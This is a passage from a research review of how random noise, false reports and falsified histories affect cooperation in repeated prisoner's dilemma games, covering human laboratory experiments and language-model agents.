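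Noise can also make a lenient strategy stable. One example is a grim trigger that punishes only after two consecutive bad rounds. Without noise, a partner can defect once, return to cooperating, and go unpunished. Noise makes this risky because an accident in the next round could set off permanent punishment. At a ratio of 4, the researchers calculate that this strategy is an equilibrium only for noise rates between about 3.3% and 27.8%.

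### How well the results replicate

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016) repeated 18 economics studies, including this experiment, for *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* and found a significant effect in the original direction for 11 of them. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this experiment among the successes in its entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. Success required only a significant effect in the original direction, so it does not confirm the exact cooperation rates or strategy shares.

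Those rates can differ considerably between groups of people. A later experiment in Nottingham, run by some of the same researchers, used the same payoffs, continuation probability and noise rate. At a ratio of 2, players there intended to cooperate in 47% of first rounds and 33% of all rounds, compared with cooperation rates of 75% and 49% at Harvard. The researchers suspect that differences in participants or game lengths explain the gap. A language model that matched one group's cooperation rate would therefore be far from the other's.

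### Making intentions visible

In the standard design, a flip changes the payoffs and leaves the partner unsure what the player intended. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, separated these effects by showing each player both the intended and the realised action of the partner, while flips still affected the payoffs. The table shows cooperation rates in the last four games, with the same continuation probability and 1/8 noise.

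| Benefit-cost ratio | Noise, intentions hidden | Noise, intentions visible | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 | 59% | 75% | 78% |

When players could see each other's intentions, cooperation returned to about the level without noise. Most of the decline had therefore come from uncertainty about intentions rather than from the flips themselves. Showing intentions removed most of the behavioural effect of noise but left its mechanical effect on payoffs.

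The comparison calls for some caution because the hidden-intention results come from the 2012 experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people between the old and new treatments. Rand and colleagues also say that their summary measures use intended actions when intentions were visible and realised actions when they were hidden. If that applies to the cooperation rates, the conclusion still holds, but the 59% corresponds to about 62% intended cooperation and the 32% to about 26%, because 1/8 noise pulls any rate towards 50%.

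When a partner's intended and realised actions differed, players' next moves matched the intention in 82% of cases. The exceptions depended on the stakes. At a ratio of 1.5, about 15% of players followed a punitive strategy, counting accidental defections as defections. At a ratio of 4, about 19% followed a tolerant one, excusing an intended defection if it accidentally came out as cooperation.

Visible intentions also simplified play. At a ratio of 4, making intentions visible raised the share of cooperative strategies that depended on at most one past round from 43% to 81%, and lowered leniency from 66% to 55%. Rand and colleagues infer that people use longer memories partly to work out what their partner intends. So an agent that stops being lenient once it can see intentions has not necessarily become less cooperative.

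The description of the noise can affect how people judge a bad outcome. In a separate test with 96 people recruited online, the researchers described the same random process either as an error or as a lottery. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how intentional a defection was when the player had chosen to cooperate. The average rating was 2.27 with the error wording and 3.33 with the lottery wording.

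### Letting players state their intentions

People can seldom observe intentions outside a laboratory, but they can ask about them. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, ran the Nottingham experiment mentioned above with 312 participants, half of them in treatments with messages. With each move, these players had to send either "I chose A" or "I chose B". Their partners saw the message and the realised action after making their own choices. Noise never altered the messages, but players could lie. The experiment therefore tests the value of claims about intentions, not how people cope with perturbed messages.

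| Benefit-cost ratio | Intended cooperation without messages | With messages | Messages that were honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25% | 21% | 68% |
| 2 | 33% | 44% | 78% |

Messages raised cooperation at a ratio of 2 but not at 1.5, where first-round cooperation fell from 39% to 28%, a marginally significant change. By contrast, cooperation almost doubled at a ratio of 1.5 in the experiment on visible intentions.

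The difference lies in how reliable players' claims were. In nearly all lies, the player had chosen to defect but claimed to have cooperated. When a move came out as a defection and the player claimed to have cooperated, the defection was accidental in 24% of cases at a ratio of 2, but in only 8% at a ratio of 1.5. Of the strategies estimated at the lower ratio, always defecting while claiming to cooperate had the highest average earnings.

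Players took the messages seriously, but gave less weight to a repeated excuse. At a ratio of 2, some partners cooperated and said so in one round, and then their move came out as a defection in the next. Players then cooperated in 52% of cases if the partner claimed to have chosen cooperation, and in 29% if it admitted choosing defection. If the partner had used the same excuse in both of the last two rounds, players cooperated in 16% of cases. An experiment that records only the response to a first excuse would miss this loss of credibility.

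Messages also make strategies harder to estimate. Each strategy has to specify what to say as well as what to do, so Arechar and colleagues began with 1,713 candidates. The final five mispredicted 26% to 30% of choices, compared with 14% or 15% for the strategies in games without messages.

### Errors in what players observe

The experiments so far flip actions. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, left actions alone and falsified the reports. Their 206 participants at New York University played with a continuation probability of 0.9. In two of the three treatments, a signal about each player's action was wrong with probability 0.1:

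- Under **perfect monitoring**, players saw the partner's true action.
- Under **public monitoring**, both players saw both signals.
- Under **private monitoring**, each player saw only the signal about its partner.

The experiment separates false reports that both players can see from false reports that only one of them sees. If signals are public, a player whose cooperation is reported as a defection knows about the error and can understand the retaliation that follows. The same retaliation looks unprovoked when signals are private, and contrite tit-for-tat fails in that situation.

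Payoffs depended only on a player's own action and the signal, so they did not reveal the other player's action. A cooperator earned 46 points after a good signal and 8 after a bad one, while a defector earned 54 or 16. Under perfect monitoring, a lottery produced the same spread of payoffs, so the three treatments differed only in information. After each game, players saw the full history of actions and signals.

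In the last four games, overall cooperation was 46% under perfect monitoring, 58% under public monitoring and 46% under private monitoring. First-round rates were 65%, 73% and 61%, respectively. Private signals did not measurably reduce cooperation, which is striking because, in theory, players must randomise in intricate ways to sustain any cooperation under them. A player who is certain that their partner is cooperating should ignore a bad signal as false, but if players ignore bad signals, defection goes unpunished.

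People coped with the noise by changing strategy. The main cooperative strategies were all lenient under public and private monitoring, but none was lenient under perfect monitoring. Players forgave less under private than public monitoring. In the abstract of the version published in 2019, Aoyagi and colleagues also report that strategies were more lenient and complex under noisy monitoring. Equal cooperation rates therefore do not show that players handle errors in the same way.

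Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) vary the relation between two public signals. In one treatment, the signals are identical when both players choose the same action and independent otherwise. If the signals differ, the actions must have differed too, so players can infer their partner's action from their own. In a control treatment, the signals are always independent, so players cannot make this inference.

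In *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Evans and Sesmero, 2022), players have to infer their partner's action from an unreliable payoff, but they never receive a false report. The experiment had 80 participants at Purdue University and a continuation probability of 0.9. Mutual cooperation paid 48 points and mutual defection 25, while a lone defector earned 60 and the partner 13. In the noisy treatment, the program added a random amount between −24 and 24 to each player's payoff. A cooperator who received between 24 and 37 points could not tell from that payoff what the partner had done. A cooperator's payoff would fall in this range about 27% of the time, whatever the partner did. Players also learned whether their partner's payoff was above or below a threshold they had chosen before the game.

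Cooperation was 40% with the shocks and 68% without them. The shocks average zero and don't change a move after a player makes it, so the lower rate reflects players' choices. The two groups cooperated about equally in the first round of the first game (61% with shocks and 57% without), but by the last three games the rates were 37% and 68%. When payoffs were ambiguous, players misjudged their partner's action 33% of the time.

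Evans and Sesmero report how often each combination of perceived action and response occurred, but these figures are shares of all rounds and not rates of response. Dividing them by the frequency of each perceived action gives a clearer picture:

| Perceived action of the partner | Player cooperates next, no noise | Player cooperates next, payoff shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 91% | 64% |
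| Defection | 14% | 15% |

Players were less likely to cooperate after perceived cooperation with noise than without it, but about as likely to cooperate after a perceived defection. Some may have defected because they doubted their own judgement, and others because they expected to escape detection. An analysis of only the responses to perceived defections would have shown almost no effect of noise.

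### Why the effect of noise varies

The experiments give conflicting results on whether noise reduces cooperation. The table below compares their results. The benefit-cost ratio for the payoff shocks comes from the payoffs above, where cooperating costs 12 points and gives the partner 35.

| Experiment | Benefit-cost ratio | Noise | Cooperation without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 4 | Flips, 1/16 | 78% | 82% |
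| Fudenberg and colleagues | 4 | Flips, 1/8 | 78% | 59% |
| Rand and colleagues | 1.5 | Flips, 1/8, intentions hidden | 49% | 32% |
| Aoyagi and colleagues | 3.8 | False public signals, 1/10 | 46% | 58% |
| Aoyagi and colleagues | 3.8 | False private signals, 1/10 | 46% | 46% |
| Evans and Sesmero | 2.9 | Payoff shocks | 68% | 40% |

The results may disagree partly because the noise-free groups differed. Evans and Sesmero compared random payoffs with fixed ones, so their noisy treatment made payoffs riskier as well as harder to interpret. Aoyagi and colleagues kept payoffs equally random in all three treatments, and their perfect-monitoring group cooperated less than the noise-free groups at Harvard and Purdue with similar ratios. If risky payoffs themselves discourage cooperation, then risk, rather than misjudged actions, caused some of the 28-point fall at Purdue. A single laboratory could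 settle this by running a treatment with random payoffs and visible actions.

Flips also reduce the expected gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. At a ratio of 4 and a noise rate of 1/8, it shrinks from 6 units to 4.5. Aoyagi and colleagues avoided this by holding expected payoffs constant. The smaller gain is unlikely to explain much of the fall in cooperation at Harvard, because players who could see each other's intentions faced the same reduction and still cooperated in 75% of rounds.

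Players also differed in what they knew about the noise. Those who received signals knew each was correct 90% of the time, while those who received payoff shocks had to draw their own conclusions about it. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, Feinberg and Snyder (2002) occasionally manipulated the payoffs shown to players and found less cooperation when they did not reveal the manipulation afterwards. Evans and Sesmero ran only three noisy sessions, and players in the same session influence one another, so the size of the effect they found is less certain than 80 participants might suggest.

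### Programmed partners

In all these experiments, people played with other people, but social psychologists have also used programs as partners. As Rand and colleagues describe it, an experiment by Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002) matched participants with a computer that played either tit-for-tat or tit-for-two-tats in a game with errors. The experimenters led participants to believe that they were playing with real people. Participants chose how much to cooperate on a continuous scale instead of simply cooperating or defecting.

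A programmed partner makes the cause of each response easier to identify. In a pair of humans, a lenient partner may be lenient because of how the participant played earlier. When the experimenter assigns the partner's strategy, any average difference between participants who face different strategies must come from the strategy. The design can therefore test whether a lenient partner helps people recover from errors, but not whether two people would recover together, because one side of every pair follows a fixed rule.

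The continuous choices also limit comparison with the economists' results. When choices are continuous, an error can make a partner slightly less generous without turning cooperation into defection, and a participant can respond by giving slightly less. The Harvard measure of leniency, whether a player cooperates after a first defection, has no direct equivalent in such a game.

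## Random action flips

The Harvard experiments flipped the moves of people who knew about the noise and could think about each defection as it happened. The same design takes only a few lines of code with language models, but so far researchers have mostly flipped the moves of strategies that models wrote before the game, rather than the moves of models playing live.

### Applying the flips

Once the program has both players' intended actions, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each player and flips that player's action if the number is below ε. It uses the actions after any flips to score the round and update the history, and records the intended actions in a log that the players can't see. The procedure is the same for live models and coded strategies.

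The random draws for the two players have to be independent. If a single draw decided for both, noise would flip both moves or neither, so two cooperators would sometimes see a mutual defection but never a defection by just one of them. Saving the random number generator's seed also helps. The experimenter can then flip moves in the same rounds for every model, so no model does better because its errors came at convenient times.

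The history contains only realised actions, so players can easily miss that their own moves were flipped. A coded strategy can keep a separate record of its intended actions, but a live model has only its prompt. Unless the prompt marks the flip, a flipped defection looks the same in the history as one the model chose.

At a noise rate of 10%, about one round in five contains a flip. Two win-stay lose-shift players need two rounds to recover from a flip, and about a third of the time another flip occurs within those two rounds. Scores at this rate therefore reflect how players cope with overlapping errors more than how they recover from a single one.

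### Strategies written in advance

Willis and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 25 cooperative, 25 aggressive and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts. The default prompt described the game and asked for a strategy in ordinary language. A "refine" prompt also had the model criticise its first attempt and rewrite it. A "prose" prompt described a real-world situation, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, asked the model for a plan, and only then had it adapt the plan to the game. GPT-4o then translated all the strategies, including Claude's, into Python. For each model and prompt, the 75 programs played one another in matches of 1,000 rounds, and they ran this tournament 20 times.

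The highest average that a pair can reach at 10% noise is the score of two players who always intend to cooperate. Each of them gets 3 points when neither move flips, 5 when only its own move flips, 0 when only its partner's does, and 1 when both do:

0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89

The next table gives the average points per round when cooperative strategies played each other. The "flips alone" column is calculated, not taken from the study, and shows what the strategies would have scored if they had intended the same moves as in the games without noise. Some entries are ranges because the noise-free score is not enough to determine whether players defected together or separately.

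| Model | Prompt | Without noise | Flips alone | With 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Default | 3.00 | 2.89 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o | Refine | 2.99 | 2.88 | 2.61 |
| GPT-4o | Prose | 2.82 | 2.72–2.75 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Default | 2.99 | 2.88 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Refine | 2.86 | 2.76–2.78 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prose | 2.64 | 2.54–2.60 | 2.51 |

With the default prompt, the two models' strategies scored almost the same without noise, at 3.00 and 2.99 points. With noise, they were 0.55 points apart. The flips themselves lowered each model's score by about 0.11 points. The remaining loss, 0.27 points for GPT-4o and 0.81 for Claude, is the behavioural effect.

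Two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points at any noise rate, so GPT-4o's cooperative strategies must on the whole have been more forgiving than tit-for-tat, although Willis and colleagues describe them as broadly similar to it. Claude's did worse than tit-for-tat. Willis and colleagues infer from scores around 2 that about half of all rounds ended in mutual defection. The true share must be somewhat lower, at most 42% for a score of 2.07, because 10% noise makes the players' moves differ in at least 18% of rounds, and those rounds average 2.5 points. The average may also hide large differences between programs, since a mixture of very forgiving and never-forgiving strategies could produce the same 2.07 as 25 mediocre ones.

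A contributing factor may have been that Claude's strategies, unlike GPT-4o's, often compared their own running total with the opponent's. A single cooperation flipped to defection puts one player five points ahead, and the gap remains after both return to cooperating. A strategy that retaliates whenever it is behind could therefore keep punishing an accident long afterwards. Willis and colleagues did not test this explanation.

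The prose prompt nearly eliminated the behavioural effect for both models. Willis and colleagues suggest that Claude interpreted accidental defections better when reasoning about a realistic situation. But its prose strategies were also the least cooperative without noise, and under noise its aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies all scored about the same. The prompt may have made the strategies less responsive to their opponents in general, rather than better at recognising accidents.

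### Whether the authors knew about the noise

A strategy may fail under noise because the model that wrote it planned poorly, or because the model did not know that errors would occur. Willis and colleagues do not say which. The clearest evidence is in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), a later study that followed the same protocol and built on the same code. It mentions in a correction note that the noisy games had their own "noise-aware" sets of strategies. This strongly suggests that the models in the later study knew about the noise when they wrote those strategies, and makes it likely that the models in the original study did too. Neither paper prints the prompts, so it is unclear whether the models also knew that the rate was 10%. Anyone who relies on these results should check the prompts in the published code.

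If the noisy games used separate strategies, the first and last columns of the table above would describe different programs. The behavioural effect would then include any changes the models made to their plans because they expected errors, as well as the programs' reactions to flips. Claude's score of 2.07 would also be more surprising, because its strategies would have failed at a problem it had been warned about.

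The entries to Axelrod's second tournament are a clearer case, since their authors wrote them for a game without noise. Knight and colleagues reran the 63 original programs with 1% noise. Matches averaged 151 rounds, so noise flipped about three moves per match, yet average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. The flips alone would have lowered it by half a percentage point. Tit-for-tat fell from first place to below tenth. The new winner cooperated in 61% of rounds, less than the average entrant.

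The researchers also added 209 modern strategies and ran this larger field with no noise, 1% noise and 5% noise. The best of the 1980s entries came 16th, 5th and 3rd. Some of the old programs had elaborate rules that brought little benefit in the original tournament but helped once errors occurred. Knight and colleagues caution that the comparison is not entirely fair, because many entrants would probably have added ways to correct errors if the rules had mentioned noise.

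### Newer models and simulated evolution

Zúñiga Bolívar applied the protocol to GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), but reported scores only for games without noise, so the newer models can't be compared with the ceiling of 2.89. The paper's evidence on noise comes from simulated evolution, which Willis and colleagues had also used.

Each simulation starts with 12 players, divided among the aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes. In each match, a player uses a strategy chosen at random from those with its attitude. After everyone has played everyone else, the program selects a player with probability proportional to its total score and replaces a randomly chosen player with a copy of it. These rounds repeat until all 12 players have the same attitude. Willis and colleagues ran 100 simulations per condition and Zúñiga Bolívar ran 500.

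Zúñiga Bolívar measures sensitivity to noise by how much noise lowers the share of simulations that end with only cooperative players. In simulations that started with four players of each attitude, noise lowered this share by about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged over the three prompts. The difference between the models is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.4), so it doesn't establish that the newer model is less sensitive to noise.

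The measure also treats a neutral outcome as a failure. Neutral and cooperative strategies behave almost identically, so a population that ends up neutral instead of cooperative has lost little. For GPT-4o's default strategies, all-cooperative outcomes fell by 11 points with noise, while neutral outcomes rose by 9 and aggressive ones by only 2. The rise in aggressive outcomes is a more direct measure of harm and can be calculated from the published results.

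| Model | Fall in all-cooperative outcomes | Rise in all-aggressive outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 points | 12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-4o | 6 points | 7 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 15 points | 17 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 points | 16 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 points | 13 points |

By this measure, the newer Claude is more sensitive to noise than the older one. The two measures differ most for the newer model's refined strategies. All-cooperative outcomes hardly changed, which Zúñiga Bolívar describes as the most noise-resilient result, but aggressive outcomes rose from 23% to 29% while neutral ones fell. The reversed gap of about 5 points between the two Claude generations is also within sampling error, so the data do not establish which generation copes better. More simulations would not fully settle the question, because each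 result depends on a single set of 25 strategies per attitude.

If every attitude earned the same payoff, chance alone would decide the simulations, and each attitude would win in proportion to its starting share. The rise in aggressive outcomes therefore does not mean that noise gives aggression an advantage. The table shows how often the four newer models' populations became aggressive, averaged over models and prompts.

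| Aggressive players at the start | Expected by chance | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 13% | 29% |
| 8 of 12 | 67% | 42% | 65% |

Noise weakened selection against aggressive strategies and brought the results close to chance, but on average selection did not favour those strategies. This may be because noise reduced what cooperative strategies earned. Averaged over the three types of opponent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's default aggressive strategies earned 1.47 points without noise and 1.51 with it, while its default cooperative strategies fell from 2.46 to 1.89. Willis and colleagues propose another explanation, that noise hides deliberate aggression by making it look accidental. The two explanations could both be true, but these scores directly show only the loss of cooperative earnings.

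### Flips during live play

A program can handle errors well if its author anticipated them. It can wait for a second defection, cooperate at random after some defections, or try to restore cooperation after a run of mutual defection, as some of Claude's aggressive strategies did. But if a defection later looks like an accident, the program can't change its rule mid-match in response. A live model rereads the whole history before every move, so it may reinterpret a defection in light of later rounds or new information. For example, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more forgiving when told that the other player could make mistakes. Live models can also fail in ways that code does not, such as by losing track of a long history.

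Very few studies appear to randomly flip language models' moves during live play. The stag hunt experiment described earlier came close, but it inverted every move of the affected agents instead of a random few. Other experiments have features that only resemble random flips.

In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. An opponent that cooperates 90% of the time is equivalent to one that always tries to cooperate but has each move flipped with 10% probability. The design can therefore measure a model's leniency towards occasional defections, but not whether two agents return to cooperation after a flip, because the opponent never retaliates and the model's own moves never flip.

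*Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) also used a randomly defecting opponent, and varied the model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. In some cases, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.1 changed the model's probability of defecting from 0.1 to 0.9. Using temperature as a source of errors changes the intended action itself, so the log doesn't record what the model would otherwise have done, and the experimenter cannot tell an error from a decision.

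Some live experiments also contain accidental flips. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, the program retries once if it can't parse a model's answer, and records a defection if the retry also fails. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* allows two retries before recording a defection, and flags any collection run in which this happens in more than 2% of decisions. Even at 2%, about a third of ten-round games between two models would contain at least one such defection if the failures were independent.

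These errors can only turn cooperation into defection, which makes them more damaging than random flips at the same rate. Suppose two tit-for-tat players begin to alternate between cooperating and defecting after one unreadable answer. If a second occurs when a player intended to cooperate, both players will defect until the game ends. Random noise would eventually turn one of those defections into cooperation, but an unreadable answer never can. The payoff-scaling study points out that its rule can only lower the measured cooperation rate. If models retaliate, the rule could lower that rate by considerably more than the share of unreadable answers.

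Cost does not seem to explain why researchers have not flipped live models' moves. The payoff-scaling study collected 2,000 ten-round games per model, or 40,000 decisions, for between $3.68 and $67, and random flips would not have added to that cost. Live models could not easily match the scale of the coded tournaments, in which Python programs played about 111 million moves for one model and one prompt.

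### Noise as a model of inconsistency

Researchers have also used action flips to interpret language-model games with no injected noise. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, simulated four textbook strategies with and without 5% noise and trained several classifiers to recognise the strategy behind a sequence of moves. The best classifier, an LSTM (a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time), was about 94% accurate on the noisy sequences. They then applied it to games between language models. The noise represents a model's own inconsistency, so the results don't show how models respond to errors.

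The payoff-scaling study, by many of the same researchers, tested a later version of the classifier at higher noise rates. This version was also trained at 0 and 5% noise. On new sequences, it was 98.5% accurate at those levels, 93.6% at 10% noise and 81.1% at 20%. The language models departed from the nearest rule in 7% to 21% of rounds, so their play was less regular than even the noisier half of the training data. About 95% of the games labelled tit-for-tat, and 97% of those labelled win-stay lose-shift, did not exactly fit any of the four rules. The researchers therefore treat the labels as describing which rule the play resembles, not which strategy the models follow.

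Flipping moves in the live games would make such labels more informative by separating strategies that look alike during unbroken cooperation. If noise flips the partner's move to defection, a player that always cooperates will keep cooperating, while tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift will defect. If noise flips the player's own move to defection, tit-for-tat will return to cooperating, but win-stay lose-shift will keep defecting. Between two players who otherwise cooperate, 60% of ten-round games would have at least one flip early enough to draw a response at 5% noise, and 85% would at 10%.

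## False reports of what was played

Flipping a player's action changes both the points in a round and the record of it. To study the effect of the record alone, an experimenter can falsify only the report. The program then awards points based on the actions both players chose but, with probability ε for each player and round, reports the opposite of the player's action to the partner.

False reports don't directly change scores, so any difference in score from a matched game with true reports comes from the agents' choices. For instance, false reports don't raise the scores of two players who always defect, but action flips would. Evans and Sesmero cite Ioannou's argument that misperception damages cooperation more than flips do, partly because a player who always defects never cooperates by accident under misperception.

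An agent can score higher under false reports without reasoning better about errors. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) tested false reports on a single agent solving lockbox puzzles. With a set probability, the program reported the opposite of what the agent's action had achieved, but this did not change the actual state of the box. The agent solved 23.3% of puzzles with true reports and nearly three times as many when 40% of reports were false. The experiment does not explain why. In a repeated game, a false report can help by luck. If two tit-for-tat players are taking turns defecting and one is shown a defection as cooperation, both cooperate in the next round.

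### When the points contradict the report

The main difficulty with the pure design is that an agent's points can expose a false report. If A and B both cooperate but the program reports to A that B defected, A can still tell from its 3 points that B cooperated.

If A then cooperates, the experimenter cannot tell whether A was lenient about a defection or worked out from the points that there had been none. A model that does not check the points may retaliate, so a comparison between models could end up measuring how carefully they read the payoff table rather than how lenient they are. A running total or the partner's score can also expose the false report.

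The simplest remedy is to withhold all points until the game ends. A model with the payoff table can still calculate what each reported outcome should have earned. However, it can't check its actual score until then, unlike people in most comparable experiments, who see their points after every round. The control games with true reports must withhold points too, or the comparison will mix the effect of false reports with the effect of missing scores.

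Another remedy is to falsify the points to match the false report, so that A reads that it scored 0 and B scored 5. The round then looks to A exactly like one in which B really defected. However, A now pursues a score that differs from the one the experimenter records. Over 100 rounds with 5% false reports, two players who always cooperate would each earn 300 points but see about 285. If the agents can exchange messages, they may also compare scores and discover the discrepancy.

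The experimenter can instead add random shocks to the points, as Evans and Sesmero did. Suppose the program adds an amount drawn uniformly from between −v and v. A cooperator scores 3 or 0 before the shock, so its points after the shock fit either move by the partner only if they fall between 3 − v and v. This happens with probability 1 − 3/(2v) when v is at least 1.5. A defector scores 5 or 1 before the shock, so the probability that its points fit either move is 1 − 2/v when v is at least 2.

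| Largest shock (v) | Cooperator cannot tell what the partner did | Defector cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 50% of rounds | 33% of rounds |
| 6 points | 75% | 67% |
| 15 points | 90% | 87% |

Hiding the partner's move from a cooperator in 90% of rounds therefore takes shocks of up to 15 points, five times the reward for mutual cooperation. Shocks can also change behavior by themselves. In Evans and Sesmero's experiment, cooperation was much lower with shocks, and players moved from mostly using tit-for-tat towards always defecting and grim trigger. A control group would need the same shocks with true reports.

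Human experiments on monitoring, such as the one by Aoyagi and colleagues, avoid the contradiction by making points depend on the signal. The player then loses points when a signal is false, so this is no longer the pure design. For language models, the best choice is probably not to show players their points, because this leaves the payoffs unchanged and adds no second source of randomness.

### Whose history is false

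A false report can reach one player or both. If both players cooperate and the program reports that A defected, for example, the experimenter also has to decide what to show A.

| Design | What A reads | What B reads |
|---|---|---|
| False report to B only | Both cooperated | A defected, B cooperated |
| False report to both, overwriting A's move | A defected, B cooperated | A defected, B cooperated |
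| False report to both, with A's true move kept | A cooperated, but B read that A defected | A defected, B cooperated |

If only B gets a false report of A's move, B's retaliation looks unprovoked to A, so contrition fails. If the program overwrites A's move in both histories, both players see the same false record, and A has a reason to accept the punishment. They read the same history as after an action flip, except for the points. This shared false record is the closest design to public monitoring in human experiments, but the prompt has to disclose the error.

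Overwriting a model's own move works only if the model does not notice, and some evidence suggests that models rarely identify such tampering. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) had 19 open-weight models answer factual questions and replaced every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", as the models wrote. The models remarked on the odd word in 1% to 46% of their replies, depending on the model. They stated that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1% of replies, and when they did comment, they often blamed a typo, a joke of their own or the user's question.

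A false move in a game is much less conspicuous than a misplaced "scarf", so models may be even less likely to flag it. But a history that includes a model's earlier reasoning could expose the change, for example if a plan to cooperate appears next to a recorded defection. Stronger models may also do better than those Cetoli tested, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters.

Experimenters can check the agents' written reasoning for doubts about the reported moves. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible procedure, in which 14 models continued a mixture of genuine and altered conversations with no hint of tampering. Other models then judged whether each continuation questioned earlier information, corrected an error or refused to go on. In a game, experimenters could use genuine histories to measure how often agents raise such doubts when nothing is wrong.

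When both players see both reports, it also matters whether errors affect the two reports together. Bao and colleagues describe a version of grim trigger for linked signals that defects only after the two players' signals differ. Two cooperators always receive matching signals in that treatment, so an error cannot trigger punishment. To keep agents from using matching signals as a clue, the program must draw errors independently for each report, as it does for action flips.

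### False entries that stay in the history

Tit-for-tat reacts to a false report once, in the next round, but a language model rereads the false entry in every prompt until it drops out of the visible history. At 5% noise, a model that sees the last two rounds has a 10% chance of reading at least one false report about its partner. With 40 rounds visible, the chance is 87%, and two entries are false on average. The amount of false information an agent reads therefore depends on both the noise rate and the length of the visible history.

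The program could correct each false entry after one round, but this can make an agent's response to the entry look unprovoked. If B retaliates against a defection that never happened, its corrected history shows mutual cooperation followed by B's own defection. B may then apologise, or continue to play as the aggressor it appears to have been. Leaving the entry in place keeps B's history coherent but lets the error influence every later move. Running both versions with the same errors would show how much of the damage comes from agents rereading the false entries in later rounds.

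Experiments without injected noise suggest that old entries in the history matter. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of models at different stages of training, with copies of each model playing one another for 200 rounds. In six games with two possible moves, showing the last 40 rounds instead of the last two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point for models with only basic pretraining, about 8 points after training on demonstrations, and about 11 points after further training on preferences or rewards. Models used as agents have normally had this further training, so a false defection that stays in the history may affect them more. However, a longer history contains more entries of every kind, so the result does not isolate the effect of a single entry.

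*The Memory Curse* reports a trust game in which one player saw two past rounds and the other saw 80. In all five models tested, the player that saw only two cooperated more, by 10 to 28 percentage points.

The same study also falsified the history directly. The players kept making real moves in the trust game, but the program replaced the oldest rounds in the 80-round visible history with invented mutual cooperation. It showed 10 points for each player in those rounds to match the invented moves. The table compares cooperation rates under several versions of the history. The first column comes from separate games in which players saw only two rounds.

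| Model | 2 true rounds only | 80 true rounds | 40 invented, 40 true | 78 invented, 2 true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 10.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 13.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 31.6% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0% | 2.2% | 11.6% | 87.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 28.5% | 45.4% |

Invented cooperation had an effect beyond hiding old defections, since players cooperated 8 to 47 percentage points more with 78 invented rounds than when they saw only two true rounds. Invented rounds raised cooperation much less when they made up only the older half of the history, which suggests that recent true moves had more influence. The effect also reinforces itself, because a player who cooperates more gives its partner more cooperative true rounds to read.

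These false entries make the past look better, whereas a false report to a cooperating pair makes it look worse. One variant mixed false defections into the traveler's dilemma, a game in which each player claims an amount of money and the lower claimant gets a bonus at the other's expense. With two true rounds visible, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 41.8% of rounds when the invented rounds were all cooperative, but in only 3.1% when they mixed extremely high and low claims. Mistral-7B's cooperation rate fell from 52.4% to 28.8%. The differences were less regular when more true rounds were visible, and each result comes from only three runs.

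*The Memory Curse* treats Llama-3.3-70B as immune because it cooperated in every round with either kind of invented history, but that conclusion may be too strong. The program drew the invented moves from the mix of moves in the original games, where Llama-3.3-70B had always cooperated. If each model's history reflected its own earlier play, Llama-3.3-70B's would have contained no false defections to react to.

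Both interventions rewrite dozens of rounds at once, including the model's own moves. They show that a false history can change play, but not how a model responds to one false report or whether it recovers.

### When reports and moves change together

In the stag hunt described earlier, Liu and colleagues changed the moves as well as the reports, so that points and reports stayed consistent. An agent that chose stag, the cooperative move, earned 4 points if the group succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that chose hare always earned 2. The experiment covered seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and every agent in a group used the same model.

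The program randomly picked which agents' moves to invert and kept the same agents for the whole game. It saved their intended moves in a hidden log and put the inverted moves, with rewritten justifications, in a public transcript. Agents chose in a fixed order, and each read the entries of the agents before it. The altered entries stayed in the transcript, so even an agent whose move the program had inverted would later read the false entry as its own.

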